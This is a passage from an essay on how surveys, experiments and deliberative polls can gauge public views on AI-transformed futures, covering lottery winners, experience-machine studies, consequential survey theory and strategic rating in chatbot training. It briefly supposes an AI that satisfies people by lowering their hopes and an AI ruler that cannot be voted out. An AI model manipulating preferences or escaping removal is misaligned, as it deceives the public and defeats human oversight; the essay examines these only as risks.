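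Most of the Swedish reduction came from shorter hours, an answer that the polls don't offer. Paulsen reviewed 22 surveys that asked the lottery question between 1955 and 2005 and concluded that the choice between continuing and stopping makes people look more committed to work than they are. The Swedish survey supports this, since about 24 percent of winners took unpaid full-time leave and 16 percent cut their hours, and most of these people would presumably count as "continuing".

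What people choose when they no longer need a wage is a separate question from whether they value the resulting life, but the evidence on the second question is fairly encouraging. A team including Erik Lindqvist surveyed almost 5,000 Swedish lottery players, and Stockholm University's *Winning the lottery* reports that winners were more satisfied with their lives many years later. They also tended to be happier, but the effect on happiness could be zero. SOFI, the university's institute for social research, gives better finances as a strong reason for the satisfaction and shorter hours as another possible one. We can't tell from the study how much the free time contributed.

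Losing a job has very different effects. Using German data that followed the same people over time, Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann found in 1998 that unemployment made people much less satisfied with life, and that the lost income explained only a small part of this. Winners can keep their jobs, while unemployed people usually want one. In a world without paid work, people couldn't keep a job, but they also wouldn't be singled out for losing one. We don't know whether they would be more like the winners or the unemployed.

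### A good life inside a machine

Some imagined futures have no real counterpart, such as a happy life in a simulation. Philosophers have discussed this example since 1974, when Robert Nozick described an "experience machine" that would give people any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank, believing that everything was really happening. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and took this to show that we care about more than how our lives feel.

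In 2010, Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in such a machine and could either stay or return to reality. Some were told nothing about their real life, some that they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and some that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Only about half chose to leave when they knew nothing about their real life or when it was luxurious. If people simply wanted contact with reality, most should have left in both cases.

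De Brigard saw this as status quo bias, a preference for whatever one already has. Dan Weijers tested that idea in 2014. He found that 84 percent of students rejected Nozick's original offer, then tried to write a version with no status quo. In it, a stranger learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, and that nearly all his best experiences came from the machine. Students had to say which life would be best for him from now on, ignoring its effects on others. A small majority chose the machine.

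Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven suspected that people also dislike the machine's tank and wires. In 2018, they reported that many more people would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences than would plug into the machine. Almost everyone in a third group would take a pill that improved their general functioning.

| Study | Choice | Chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Plug into the machine | 16% |
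| Hindriks and Douven | Plug into the machine | 29% |
| De Brigard | Stay in, real life unknown | 46% |
| De Brigard | Stay in, real life in luxury | 50% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Take a pill for pleasant experiences | 53% |
| Weijers | Best life for a stranger who has had both | 55% |
| De Brigard | Stay in, real life in prison | 87% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Take a pill that improves functioning | 89% |

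These versions differ in more than the bias they were meant to remove. Someone who takes a pill still lives among real people, unlike someone in the machine. Judging what is best for a stranger also differs from choosing for oneself, because a person may pick reality out of duty or pride while accepting that she would be better off in the machine. Preferring to stay put isn't necessarily a bias. De Brigard's students would have had to leave everyone they had ever known, and loyalty to those people seems reasonable even if they turn out to be simulated. The groups were also small, so the difference between 46 and 50 percent isn't meaningful.

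Still, the gap between 16 percent and about half is large, and it depends mainly on whether people imagine themselves already in the simulation. If an AI asked people today whether to move them into one, most would say no. If it moved them anyway and asked afterwards, many would probably want to stay. Both answers could be sincere, and neither would show that the other was a mistake.

### People who already use AI

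One way around the limits of imagination is to ask people who already live with part of the imagined future. The Anthropic Public Record (Anthropic, 2026), a survey by the company that makes the chatbot Claude, does this for AI. The polling firm YouGov collected answers online from nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54 percent worried that it would cause job losses, compared with 70 percent of those who didn't use it at all.

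The second most common fear, shared by 56 percent of respondents, was cognitive dependency, the worry that people will become unable to think for themselves. Only about a fifth of these respondents expected significant disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who didn't worry about dependency. Anthropic concludes that the fear is so far mostly "anticipatory".

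These results might mean that experience with AI calms people down, and that the fears resemble healthy people's forecasts about dialysis. Selection could also explain them, if people who worry less are more likely to start using AI. Suppose 660 of 1,000 people worry about job losses, 340 don't, and nobody ever changes their mind. If a fifth of the worried and a third of the unworried start using AI every day, there will be 132 worried users and about 113 unworried ones. Then 54 percent of users and 70 percent of everyone else will be worried, as in the survey.

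The result on dependency could arise in the same way. A man who fears that AI will weaken his mind avoids it, so he would lose little if it went away. A woman without this fear builds her working day around AI and would miss it badly. Her answer could even be a sign of the dependency he fears. Nobody in the survey had AI taken away, so the disruption they expected is also a forecast.

About 6 percent of respondents used AI daily both at work and at home, and they worried less about every harm on the list. Nearly two-thirds of them described themselves as early adopters of technology, compared with 30 percent of the public. Anthropic thinks their lower worry probably reflects this outlook, which would be a form of selection. To separate the effect of experience from selection, researchers would have to follow the same people as they start using AI, or give it to some of them at random.

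### Stockholm before and after

Selection is much less of a problem when a whole city gets the new policy at once. In a trial from January to July 2006, Stockholm charged drivers for entering or leaving the inner city on weekdays. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. Shortly before the trial, only about a third of residents supported the charge. That September, about 53 percent of the city's voters chose to bring it back. Support rose to around 70 percent over the next few years.

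Many residents seem to have judged the policy differently after living with it, perhaps because the benefits surprised them once they saw the emptier streets. The vote can't prove this, because debate and press coverage also changed. Several surrounding municipalities, whose residents also had to pay, held their own votes, and most rejected the policy.

Gothenburg introduced a similar charge in 2013, and support rose there too, though a majority still rejected it in a referendum the next year. In a 2016 study, Maria Börjesson, Jonas Eliasson and Carl Hamilton concluded that the rise came mostly from status quo bias, because the charge had become normal, and that people hadn't found its benefits larger or its costs smaller than they expected. In Stockholm, Eliasson found that more than half of those who had changed their minds believed they had liked the charge all along.

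This makes later approval harder to interpret. If people come to accept whatever is in place, they might also have come to accept a worse policy. And if they forget their earlier opinion, researchers can't find out what changed it by asking them. Stockholm had one advantage over most imagined futures, because the trial ended before the vote. Residents had recently lived both with and without the charge, and either result was still possible.

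### Choosing to become someone else

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some choices, the problem is deeper than inaccurate forecasting. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned in any other way and that also change what they care about. Having a first child is the main everyday example, and becoming a vampire is the more colourful one. Applied to a described future, the argument runs roughly as follows:

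1. To choose rationally, a person compares how valuable each option would be for her, allowing for how likely each outcome is.
2. The value of living in a future depends on what living there would be like for her.
3. If the experience is of a radically new kind, she can know what it is like only by having it.
4. Life in some described futures would be radically new to her.
5. So she can't assign values to those futures, and can't choose between them rationally in this way.

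Even if a respondent can learn what an imagined future would be like, living in it may change her preferences, and she then has to decide whether her present or later preferences should count. Lottery winners show a mild version of this change. *The Causal Effects of Wealth on Political Participation and Political Preferences* (Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues, 2023) found that winning made Swedes more opposed to taxes on wealth, property and inheritance. People could likewise answer a survey about taxing the owners of AI differently after AI had made them rich.

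Richard Pettigrew has replied that decision theory can handle this kind of ignorance, so the conclusion doesn't follow. If a woman doesn't know whether a life would be worth 2 or 8 to her, and thinks both equally likely, she can value it at 5. Paul objects that she would be choosing by statistics about other people instead of by her own understanding of what she wants. That is a serious drawback for someone deciding whether to have a child, but it matters less for an AI or a legislator, because both have to rely on statistics about people anyway.

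Pettigrew's reply depends on statistics that don't exist for imagined futures. A prospective parent can ask millions of parents, and someone facing dialysis can look at patients' recorded moods. Other philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman, have stressed how much people can learn from such testimony. But nobody can testify about life under superintelligence, so the 2, the 8 and the equal odds would all be guesses.

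The second premise is easier to challenge. Much of what people value about a future doesn't depend on what it would be like to live there. A retired teacher can reject a ruler she couldn't remove without knowing how daily life under that ruler would feel, because she objects to the arrangement itself and understands it well enough without living under it. People can probably judge who should hold power, or whether a system treats people fairly, better than they can judge whether they would enjoy a life of permanent leisure.

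The third premise distinguishes too sharply between people who have had an experience and people who have not. People have been on long holidays, out of work or retired, and have learned something about a world without jobs from each. People also learn less from experience than the premise implies. The dialysis patients had presumably known what it was like to be healthy, but they still overestimated how happy health would make them.

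Paul's answer is that a person can choose a transformative experience to find out what it is like and who she will become. This may be a good reason to become a parent or move abroad, but it is a poor reason for an AI to transform everyone's lives, because many people don't want to find out and may be unable to return to their old lives if they dislike the result.

### Contentment as evidence

If people can't judge a future beforehand, an AI might aim for whatever they will approve of afterwards. This is risky because people can become content with things they had good reason to refuse. Philosophers call such preferences adaptive. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster compared them to that of the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

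The economist Amartya Sen cited a health survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5 percent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 percent of widows did, even though widows were generally among the worst-off people in that society. The widows were very unlikely to have been that much healthier. They seem to have learned to expect so little that they no longer thought poor health was worth mentioning.

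An AI that maximised later approval would have an incentive to use this. It could satisfy people by improving their lives or by lowering their hopes, and the second might be easier. Konya and colleagues' 2023 formula partly guards against this by scoring futures according to people's will at the time the system acts. But it also counts people's present mistakes in full, including any like those that healthy people made about dialysis.

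Adaptation by itself doesn't discredit contentment. The dialysis patients' good moods were apparently real, and a doctor who dismissed them would be making the same mistake as the healthy people. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has argued that others are too quick to explain away disabled people's satisfaction with their lives as adaptive preference, when disabled people may know more about those lives. But kidney failure still does harm, even to patients in good moods. A healthy person has good reason to avoid it even if she would eventually be just as cheerful, because it would take up her time and limit what she could do.

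It helps to ask how the contentment came about. A man who moves to the country and comes to prefer it has learned something, and he will probably still prefer it when he has the chance to move back. Someone who tells himself that cities are horrible because he can't afford to leave the country may change his mind as soon as he gets the money. Elster suggested a similar test of whether a preference survives once the missing option becomes available, but few of Sen's widows ever got such an option.

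Suppose the AI that governs every country and can't be voted out has been in power for fifty years, and 90 percent of people say they are glad. They may have learned that it governs better than the politicians their grandparents elected. They may also have stopped thinking about elections because there are none. Finding out would require letting them vote on whether to keep the AI and acting on the result, which their world doesn't allow.

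## Making answers count: consequential questions and corrections

If people living under an AI could vote on whether to keep it, they would know that their answers mattered. Most surveys don't give people that assurance, and economists have found that this greatly affects what they say. A survey is consequential if respondents believe their answers may affect a decision they care about. A question is incentive-compatible if answering truthfully best serves the respondent. A consequential survey whose questions are not incentive-compatible gives people a reason to mislead.

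### Why a small chance can be enough

Richard Carson and the economist Theodore Groves published the main theory of such surveys in 2007. In a 2011 commentary on that theory, *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, they argue that answering a survey is economic behaviour like any other if a government or company uses the results. People can then influence a decision through their answers, as they can by voting, so economists can work out which answer serves each person best.

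Suppose a town is thinking of planting trees along its river and asks residents whether it should. If it goes ahead, every household will pay a tax of t. The trees are worth v to one resident, so she gains v − t if the town plants them and nothing if it doesn't. Let p be the chance of planting if she answers no, and p + d the chance if she answers yes. Her expected gain is p(v − t) with a no and (p + d)(v − t) with a yes. The difference is

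gain from answering yes = d × (v − t)

If the trees are worth $50 to her, the tax is $30 and d is one in a thousand, answering yes gains her 2 cents on average. A neighbour who values the trees at $20 would lose 1 cent on average by saying yes. A smaller d shrinks both amounts but never turns a gain into a loss, so each of them does best by answering honestly, whatever other people say. If d is zero, nobody gains or loses anything by either answer, so economic theory can't predict what people will say.

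Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012) give a formal proof in *Truth in Consequentiality* and set out the conditions it needs. One is that the town can make everyone pay, including those who said no. If payment is voluntary, a resident can say yes to get the project started and then leave others to fund it. The cost t then doesn't affect her answer, so she says yes if the trees are worth anything to her.

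This changes how to interpret the Montana fish experiment, because saying yes to the hypothetical letter cost nothing and might have encouraged the charity to raise funds. Carson and Groves expect surveys about donations to overstate what a good is worth, and real donations to understate it because people free ride. They therefore think it makes little sense to call the whole gap between the two a bias in the survey.

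The question must also be a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, so that the answer affects no other offer. Carson, Groves and colleagues (2004), in *Probabilistic Influence and Supplemental Benefits*, mention votes on school funding as a case where this condition fails. A voter may prefer the proposed budget to the present one but vote against it because she expects the school district to come back with a smaller request that she likes even better.

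Finally, respondents must believe that their answers count, meaning that more yes answers can make the project more likely and never make it less likely. Carson points out that a binding vote and an advisory survey must meet the same conditions, so a survey that only informs a government can still be incentive-compatible. Respondents who expect a survey to matter may well be right. The Coast Guard later put in place a version of the escort plan from the Exxon Valdez survey, though the plan drew on an earlier risk assessment and might have gone ahead anyway.

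### Ticket stubs and rows of trees

Carson and colleagues tested the theory at a sports-card show in Tucson, Arizona, and later published the experiment in *Consequentiality* (Carson, Groves and List, 2014). The figures below come from the 2004 draft. Groups of visitors voted on whether everyone in the room should pay $10 and receive a ticket stub from the baseball game in which Cal Ripken Jr. broke the world record for consecutive games. In some groups, a majority for yes was binding. In others, a die roll decided whether a majority for yes took effect, with a chance of 80, 50 or 20 percent. Another set of people voted knowing that the result would have no effect.

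Craig Landry and John List ran a similar experiment with American football ticket stubs. *Consequentiality and contingent values* (Poe and Vossler, 2009) reports both experiments. The table shows the percentage who voted yes, by the chance that a majority vote would take effect.

| Experiment | 100% | 80% | 50% | 20% | No chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball stub, $10 | 46 | 41 | 48 | 44 | 60 |
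| Football stub, $5 | 33 | – | 32 | – | 84 |
| Football stub, $10 | 19 | – | 20 | – | 75 |

Support was about the same whenever the vote might count, and jumped when it couldn't. This pattern is consistent with the theory, but not with the simple assumption that respondents answer honestly. Most of the groups had only 46 to 64 people, so a ten-point difference between a vote that was certain to count and one that only might could have gone undetected. The jump in the football experiment, however, is far too large to be chance.

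Carson and colleagues also gave two groups a reason to vote dishonestly. If a majority voted yes, everyone was sure to get a baseball stub, and the die decided only whether they had to pay $10 for it. With a 20 percent chance of paying, the stub cost $2 on average, so someone who valued it at $5 did better by voting yes, even though she wouldn't have bought it for $10. Support rose to 71 percent in that group, compared with 58 percent in the group with an 80 percent chance of paying, so people evidently noticed the incentive and acted on it.

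Vossler and colleagues ran an experiment closer to an ordinary survey. In Quebec City, 220 people each voted on twelve proposals to plant rows of trees on farmland, at costs from 10 to 75 Canadian dollars. Three of the four groups knew that they might have to pay for a real planting, and their votes led to three plantings. The fourth group knew only that policymakers would see the results. For a middle-sized project, its members would pay an average of C$59.63, compared with C$45.05 in the group with the clearest rules for real payment.

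The researchers then asked people how much they thought public authorities would take their choices into account. Of the 55 people in the survey-only group, 25 expected their choices to have weak influence at best. With those 25 excluded, the group's results no longer differed significantly from those of any of the groups that might have to pay.

That is encouraging, but only 30 people were left in the survey group, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The researchers also didn't randomly assign who would believe in the survey's influence. People who trust the government to listen may differ in other ways, such as thinking more carefully about what it will cost them.

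Other evidence supports this. Poe and Vossler describe an experiment in which students voted on paying for a recycling container in a campus building. Their estimated willingness to pay was about twice as high in a purely hypothetical vote as in a binding one. When the organisers said they would treat the votes as advice, it didn't differ significantly from that in the binding vote. The Rhode Island village was using the survey, which predicted the referendum result well, to decide whether to hold a vote at all. At a cost of $250 a quarter, 48.4 percent of respondents said yes, and 45.7 percent of voters later did.

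In all these tests, people had a substantial chance of affecting the outcome. According to the theory, a one-in-a-million chance should work as well as one in five, but the smaller chance is worth only 0.002 cents to the resident who stands to gain $20 from the trees. She still loses nothing by answering honestly, but she has too little to gain to bother reading the question twice. If she answers a national survey carefully, it is probably out of habit or public spirit.

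People may also not realize that answering truthfully is in their interest. In *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) reviewed experiments on rules that in theory reward truthful reports, and concluded that the most popular rules for getting people to report their beliefs discourage truthfulness. Votes seem easier to understand. Poe and Vossler combined four laboratory studies in which the researchers had set what a yes was worth to each voter. In those studies, 92 percent of 603 votes matched the voter's interest.

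### Warnings, certainty questions and oaths

Many researchers can't promise that anyone will act on their survey, so they try to correct the answers instead. The most common method is "cheap talk", a short warning, given before the question, that people tend to overstate what they would pay. Penn and Hu (2019) combined 67 studies in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* and found that such warnings lower stated values by about 20 percent on average. The warnings worked better for public goods and when the survey also reminded people of their budgets.

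A cut of that size would nearly correct a typical survey but leave most of the error in a bad one. If people overstate by a factor of 1.35, the median in one of the meta-analyses, the warning brings the factor down to 1.08. If they overstate by a factor of 2.6, the factor stays above 2.

Carson and Groves object that nobody has explained why the warning should work. Someone who already does best by answering honestly has no reason to change her answer. If she lowers her figure, she may have taken the warning to mean that earlier buyers regretted their purchase, or that other people won't pay their share. She would then be valuing a worse programme than the one described. *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice experiments* (Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, 2025) reviewed 172 articles and found that the warnings varied widely in length, wording and effect. Most of the articles didn't make the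 warning's text available, so readers often can't judge what respondents took it to mean.

Another method is to ask people how sure they are after they answer. A researcher might use a scale from 1 to 10 and count a yes as a no unless the person chose at least 8. Penn and Hu (2023), in *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions*, found that this worked better than cheap talk but sometimes overcorrected, giving values below the real ones.

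The cutoff is hard to choose. Suppose 60 of 100 people say they would give $20. Of these, 40 are at least 7 out of 10 sure, 30 are at least 8 and 18 are at least 9. If 30 people really give, 8 is the right cutoff, but the researcher knows this only after collecting the money. Researchers can't check answers about imagined futures this way. It isn't even clear which way to correct them. Researchers can count a doubtful yes to a donation as a no because keeping one's money is the obvious alternative, but they can't count a doubtful vote for a world of guaranteed jobs as a vote for guaranteed incomes.

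Some researchers ask people to swear to tell the truth. In *Referenda Under Oath* (2017), by Jacquemet, James and colleagues, people who signed an oath were significantly less likely to vote for a public good in a hypothetical referendum. The wording and timing of an oath probably matter. Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior* describes research on income reporting in which pledges worked better just before people reported than at the start of the session. An oath should deter people from lying, but it can't correct sincere mistakes about what they would do unless signing makes them think harder.

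All these methods push answers down, which is a problem if the answers were already right. *Are we doing more harm than good?* (2024), a working paper from the University of Tennessee, raises this concern about surveys that respondents may already regard as consequential. If people in such a survey truthfully value a wetland at $50 and a warning lowers the figure by the average 20 percent, the survey will report $40. The error may often be smaller, because Penn and Hu found that warnings have more effect when the real bias is larger. But a researcher who doesn't know how large the bias is can't tell whether a warning made the answers more accurate or less.

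A better first step is to find out whether respondents think their answers matter. Rondeau and Vossler (2024), in *Incentive compatibility and respondent beliefs*, reviewed the evidence and found that the information in a survey can significantly change this belief. Taking respondents' beliefs into account can make the results more valid. Researchers still have to decide what to do about people who expect their answers to have no effect. Dropping them has the same drawback as dropping protesters, since people who distrust the government may want different things from it.

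### Applying the conditions to imagined futures

Surveys about imagined futures meet none of these conditions. They rarely state a cost, and nobody could collect it even if they did, so v and t in the formula are both whatever the respondent imagines.

A vote on escort ships was about one programme, but "a world run by superintelligent AI" could arrive in many versions and through thousands of separate decisions. Someone who would accept it under strict public control may reject it in a poll, just as a voter may reject a school budget in the hope of a better one. This is a sensible way to bargain, and an AI that took the rejection as a final judgment would misread it.

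No respondent can think that her answer will noticeably change how the world looks in 2100, but she may reasonably think that it could affect a newspaper headline next week or a bill in Congress next year. The survey is then consequential, but for a different decision from the one it asks about. If she wants tighter rules for AI companies now, her best answer is the one that makes the public look most worried, whatever she thinks of the distant future.

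Telling people that an AI will act on their answers would make those answers matter, but it wouldn't make them give anything up or limit the question to a single offer. In the baseball experiment, support was highest where people could vote for something and probably leave without paying. This suggests that a badly designed offer can inflate support even when answers have real effects.

### Answers that reached a model

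Companies have gone further with chatbot rules, which they can change within months. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", written principles that a model uses to judge its own replies. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's suggestions, casting over 38,000 votes on 1,127 statements.

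Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a public constitution and used it to train a small research model. About half of the public constitution's ideas overlapped with those in the constitution the company had written itself. The model did about as well in language and mathematics as one trained on the company's version and showed less bias in a test covering nine social categories. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it added a principle from the public constitution about being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities.

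In 2025, OpenAI asked just over 1,000 people from several countries to rank possible replies to contentious requests and explain their choices. It then compared their rankings with those implied by its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The rankings mostly agreed. Where they didn't, staff drafted possible changes, adopted some and rejected or postponed others. For example, OpenAI declined to relax its rule on political messages tailored to particular people.

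In 2026, Anthropic asked many more people for their views but said less about what it would do with the answers. Its announcement, *Inviting hard questions* (2026), mentions the survey of 52,000 Americans and another of 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries, and invites the public to send in questions. The company promises to report the specific actions it takes in response, but the announcement names no rule or model that the answers have changed. Most of the people surveyed answered before this promise, so it can't have affected how seriously they took the questions.

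In all these exercises, the company decided which views to act on. This needn't discourage honest answers, since an advisory vote works like a binding one as long as more support makes a change more likely. But participants had no way to know whether more support would have that effect. If OpenAI was never going to relax its rule on political messages, d was zero for that question. A company could deal with this by saying beforehand which rules are open to change and how much support a change would need.

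Participants who rank chatbot replies also give up nothing. A person can say she wants chatbots to refuse all medical questions without losing the answers she would have received, and other users would also lose answers under such a rule. The exercises show that companies can turn public judgments into working rules, but not that people would accept those rules once they had to live with them.

### Why people might exaggerate to an AI

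People can exaggerate their views in a rating but not in a yes-or-no vote. Suppose five people each rate how cautious an AI should be from 0 to 10, the AI adopts the average, and each person wants the result to be as close as possible to their own ideal. Their ideals are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 10. If everyone is honest, the average is 5.6. If the person whose ideal is 6 reports 8 instead, the average rises to 6, which is the result they want.

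The others can do the same. If everyone knows what the others want and keeps adjusting, the ratings settle at 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10. The average is then 5, and nobody can get a result she prefers by changing her own rating. That result is not unreasonable, but the ratings now make the group look sharply divided, even though four of the five people want something between 3 and 6. An AI that used these ratings to learn how strongly people feel would be badly misled.

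The median, the middle answer when all are put in order, removes the temptation. With honest reports the median is 5, and it stays at 5 if the person at 6 reports 8. She could change it only by reporting a number below 5, which would move it further from what she wants. The same reasoning holds for everyone else, so nobody gains by lying.

This protection has a drawback, because the median ignores how far the other answers are from it. Suppose five people rate two futures from 0 to 10. They give the first 6, 6, 6, 0 and 0, and they all give the second a 5. The first has the higher median, even though two of the five gave it the lowest possible rating. Choosing the future with the highest median also gives people a reason to exaggerate again, because someone who slightly prefers one future can give it a 10 and the other a 0.

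More options make matters worse. Carson and Groves describe a person who likes option C best, then A, then B. If she thinks C can't win, she should vote for A to keep B out, and her vote will hide her real favourite. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when three or more options can win and people may rank them in any order, every voting rule sometimes rewards a dishonest vote, unless one person's vote always decides the result. An AI choosing among millions of possible futures can't avoid this problem by counting votes differently.

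The same problem affects the ratings that companies use to train chatbots. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), by Thomas Kleine Buening, Jiarui Gan and colleagues, studies raters who misreport their preferences to pull a model towards what they want. It proves that existing training methods don't prevent this, including those designed to respect a variety of views. Even one dishonest rater can move the model arbitrarily far from what is best for the group.

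The paper also proves that, in the worst case, any method under which nobody gains by lying does k times worse than the best possible model, where k is the number of raters. With ten raters, that could mean getting only a tenth of the achievable benefit. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes a median and is more cautious where there is little data. It makes lying nearly pointless and approaches the best result as raters and ratings increase, but only if the ratings cover the relevant behaviour well enough. That condition is hard to meet for a chatbot and much harder for futures unlike anything people have known.

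Another protection is to charge people for their influence, an idea Groves helped develop in the 1970s. Suppose Ana would pay $30 to have a world of guaranteed jobs instead of one of guaranteed incomes, while Ben would pay $20 and Carla $25 for the reverse. Incomes win by $45 to $30. Each person then pays whatever their presence costs the others. Without Ben, jobs would have won by $30 to $25, so his presence costs the other two $5 in total, and he pays that amount. Carla pays $10 for the same reason, and Ana pays nothing. If Ana claims $50 instead, jobs win, but she pays the $45 that the others lose, for something worth $30 to her.

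Under this rule, nobody acting alone gains by lying, and the result still reflects how strongly people feel. But someone has to collect real money, and a group can cheat by coordinating its members' claims. Rich people can also afford to bid more for the world they want. This is a familiar weakness of contingent valuation, but it is much harder to accept when the winning bid shapes everybody's life.

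It is hard to say how much people would exaggerate. In Quebec, only one of the 55 people in the survey-only group said that thinking about other voters had affected their choices. A quarter said so in the group that might have to pay but didn't know how the votes would decide the outcome. Vossler and colleagues suspect that most people couldn't see how to gain by lying, and they warn that their results may not hold for heated topics on which people have entrenched political views. AI is becoming such a topic, and campaign groups could tell their supporters what to answer.

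An AI company could make this harder by keeping secret how it combines the answers. But Konya and colleagues hold that people express their will only when they understand how their acts affect the future, and people who don't know what an AI will do with their answers lack that understanding.

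## Information, discussion and nearer questions

When answers have consequences, people have a reason to be honest, but that can't help someone who has no opinion yet or misunderstands the question. Researchers have tried to help by giving people information and time to discuss it, and by asking for the reasons behind their wishes. Researchers have also asked about values instead of preferred outcomes, and about upcoming decisions instead of distant futures.

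### A weekend of information

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in 1988 to find out what the public would think if it knew more about an issue. Researchers survey a random sample of people and give them a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. Participants discuss the proposals in small moderated groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and then answer the survey again. If this works, participants rely less on guesses and are less likely to invent an opinion on the spot.

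Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford ran a poll of this kind about chatbots for Meta in October 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people in four countries spent a weekend discussing 38 proposals. Software moderated their video discussions by managing the queue to speak, prompting quiet members and stepping in when someone was rude. Participants answered surveys before and after the weekend, as did a control group of 1,108 people who had no discussions. The table gives the participants' answers to both surveys.

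| Percentage of participants who | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed chatbots using past conversations without telling the user | 43 → 57 | 49 → 62 | 36 → 47 | 36 → 52 |
| Wanted humanlike chatbots | 48 → 48 | 42 → 40 | 38 → 54 | 39 → 43 |
| Thought AI has a positive impact | 78 → 82 | 56 → 61 | 66 → 75 | 50 → 54 |
| Knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate | 25 → 33 | 40 → 60 | 29 → 46 | 34 → 50 |

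People learned something, but half of the Americans still couldn't say afterwards what a hallucination is (a chatbot making things up). Opposition to the secret use of past conversations rose by 11 to 16 points in every country.

Some of these opinions would have changed even without the weekend. Germans' average rating of chatbots that pass for human without telling the user fell by 0.69 on a ten-point scale, but it also fell by 0.50 in the German control group. Chang and colleagues compared the changes in the two groups on 36 questions in each of the four countries. Thirty of the 144 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about seven. So the weekend changed some opinions, but most comparisons showed no clear effect. The lab argues that the opinions that did not change are worth knowing, because people kept them after hearing the case against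 them.

The samples were not fully random. The polling firm YouGov interviewed about 16,300 members of its online panels, which people join by choice. A third were interested in the event, and about 9 percent of those interviewed took part. Weighting corrected for age, sex and education, but it can't correct for participants' unusual willingness to spend a weekend discussing chatbots. The control group doesn't solve this problem, because its members had also said they were interested.

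### Whether groups polarise or follow the briefing

Discussion among like-minded people can make them more extreme. In a 2005 experiment in Colorado, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had groups from liberal Boulder and groups from conservative Colorado Springs discuss global warming and two other issues. The liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. Such polarization is a long-standing objection to discussion, but a deliberative poll mixes people with different views and makes sure they hear both sides.

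The evidence from Meta's forum is mostly reassuring, since the views of people who had used chatbots and people who hadn't generally moved closer together. Among the exceptions, the gap between Brazilian men and women over humanlike chatbots grew from 7 to 14 points. Brazilians as a whole also became slightly more divided on that question, as the shares for and against both grew. But the share who answered "don't know" fell from 11 to 3.5 percent, so much of that growth may have come from people making up their minds.

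A second objection is that participants absorb whatever the briefing favours. If the briefing alone explained the changes, people who read the same one should have shifted in the same direction, but Spaniards became keener on humanlike chatbots while Germans became less keen. The rise in favourable views of AI in all four countries is more suspicious, because an AI company paid for the event. Yet participants in all four countries also became more likely to agree that chatbots reproduce biases from their training data, which an advertisement would be unlikely to teach. Many had also tried a chatbot for the first time between the surveys, which could have improved their opinion of AI. A better test would be to give several groups different briefings that experts considered balanced and see whether the groups reached similar conclusions.

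Newer forums have moved on to AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users, and to particular laws. In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India discussed agents in a forum backed by six companies, including Meta and Microsoft. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if the agent had safeguards, such as needing the user's approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that participants in both countries wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking them about it rather than guessing from their language or location.

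Answers like these are more useful than a yes or no because they identify the condition people care about. Participants here could say which safeguards they wanted, whereas respondents had to imagine them when Dreksler and colleagues left safeguards out of a question.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll from the previous month about a Colorado law on algorithms that help make decisions, such as those about jobs or housing. The poll had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The Colorado sample of 52 has a margin of error of about 14 points, so it can detect only large changes.

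Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* proposes that when a chatbot changes a user's views, the change should resemble the one that taking part in a deliberative poll on the same topic would have produced. This test is reasonable for topics on which researchers can write a good briefing.

Writing a briefing about a world run by superintelligent AI would be much harder, because experts have no evidence on how such an AI would govern. Two honest briefings could contain opposite predictions, and participants who read different ones would be judging different worlds. More information helps with the fourth premise only when the information exists. Discussion also doesn't remove hypothetical bias, because participants still give nothing up when they answer the second survey.

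### What a wish is for

People often ask for a means when they care about an end. A manager may say she wants AI to answer her email, but she would gain little if her employer filled the time saved with more work. An interviewer can ask what she wants the time for.

For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited Claude users to be interviewed by Claude, which had a list of questions and instructions to follow up on the answers. 80,508 people took part, in 70 languages. Anthropic had earlier tested the tool on 1,250 professionals. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, the central question was "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Claude then asked what achieving this would make possible.

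Many people who first mentioned productivity turned out to want something outside work. Some wanted to automate email so they could spend more time with family. An office worker in Colombia said that being more efficient had let them cook with their mother the previous Tuesday instead of finishing tasks.

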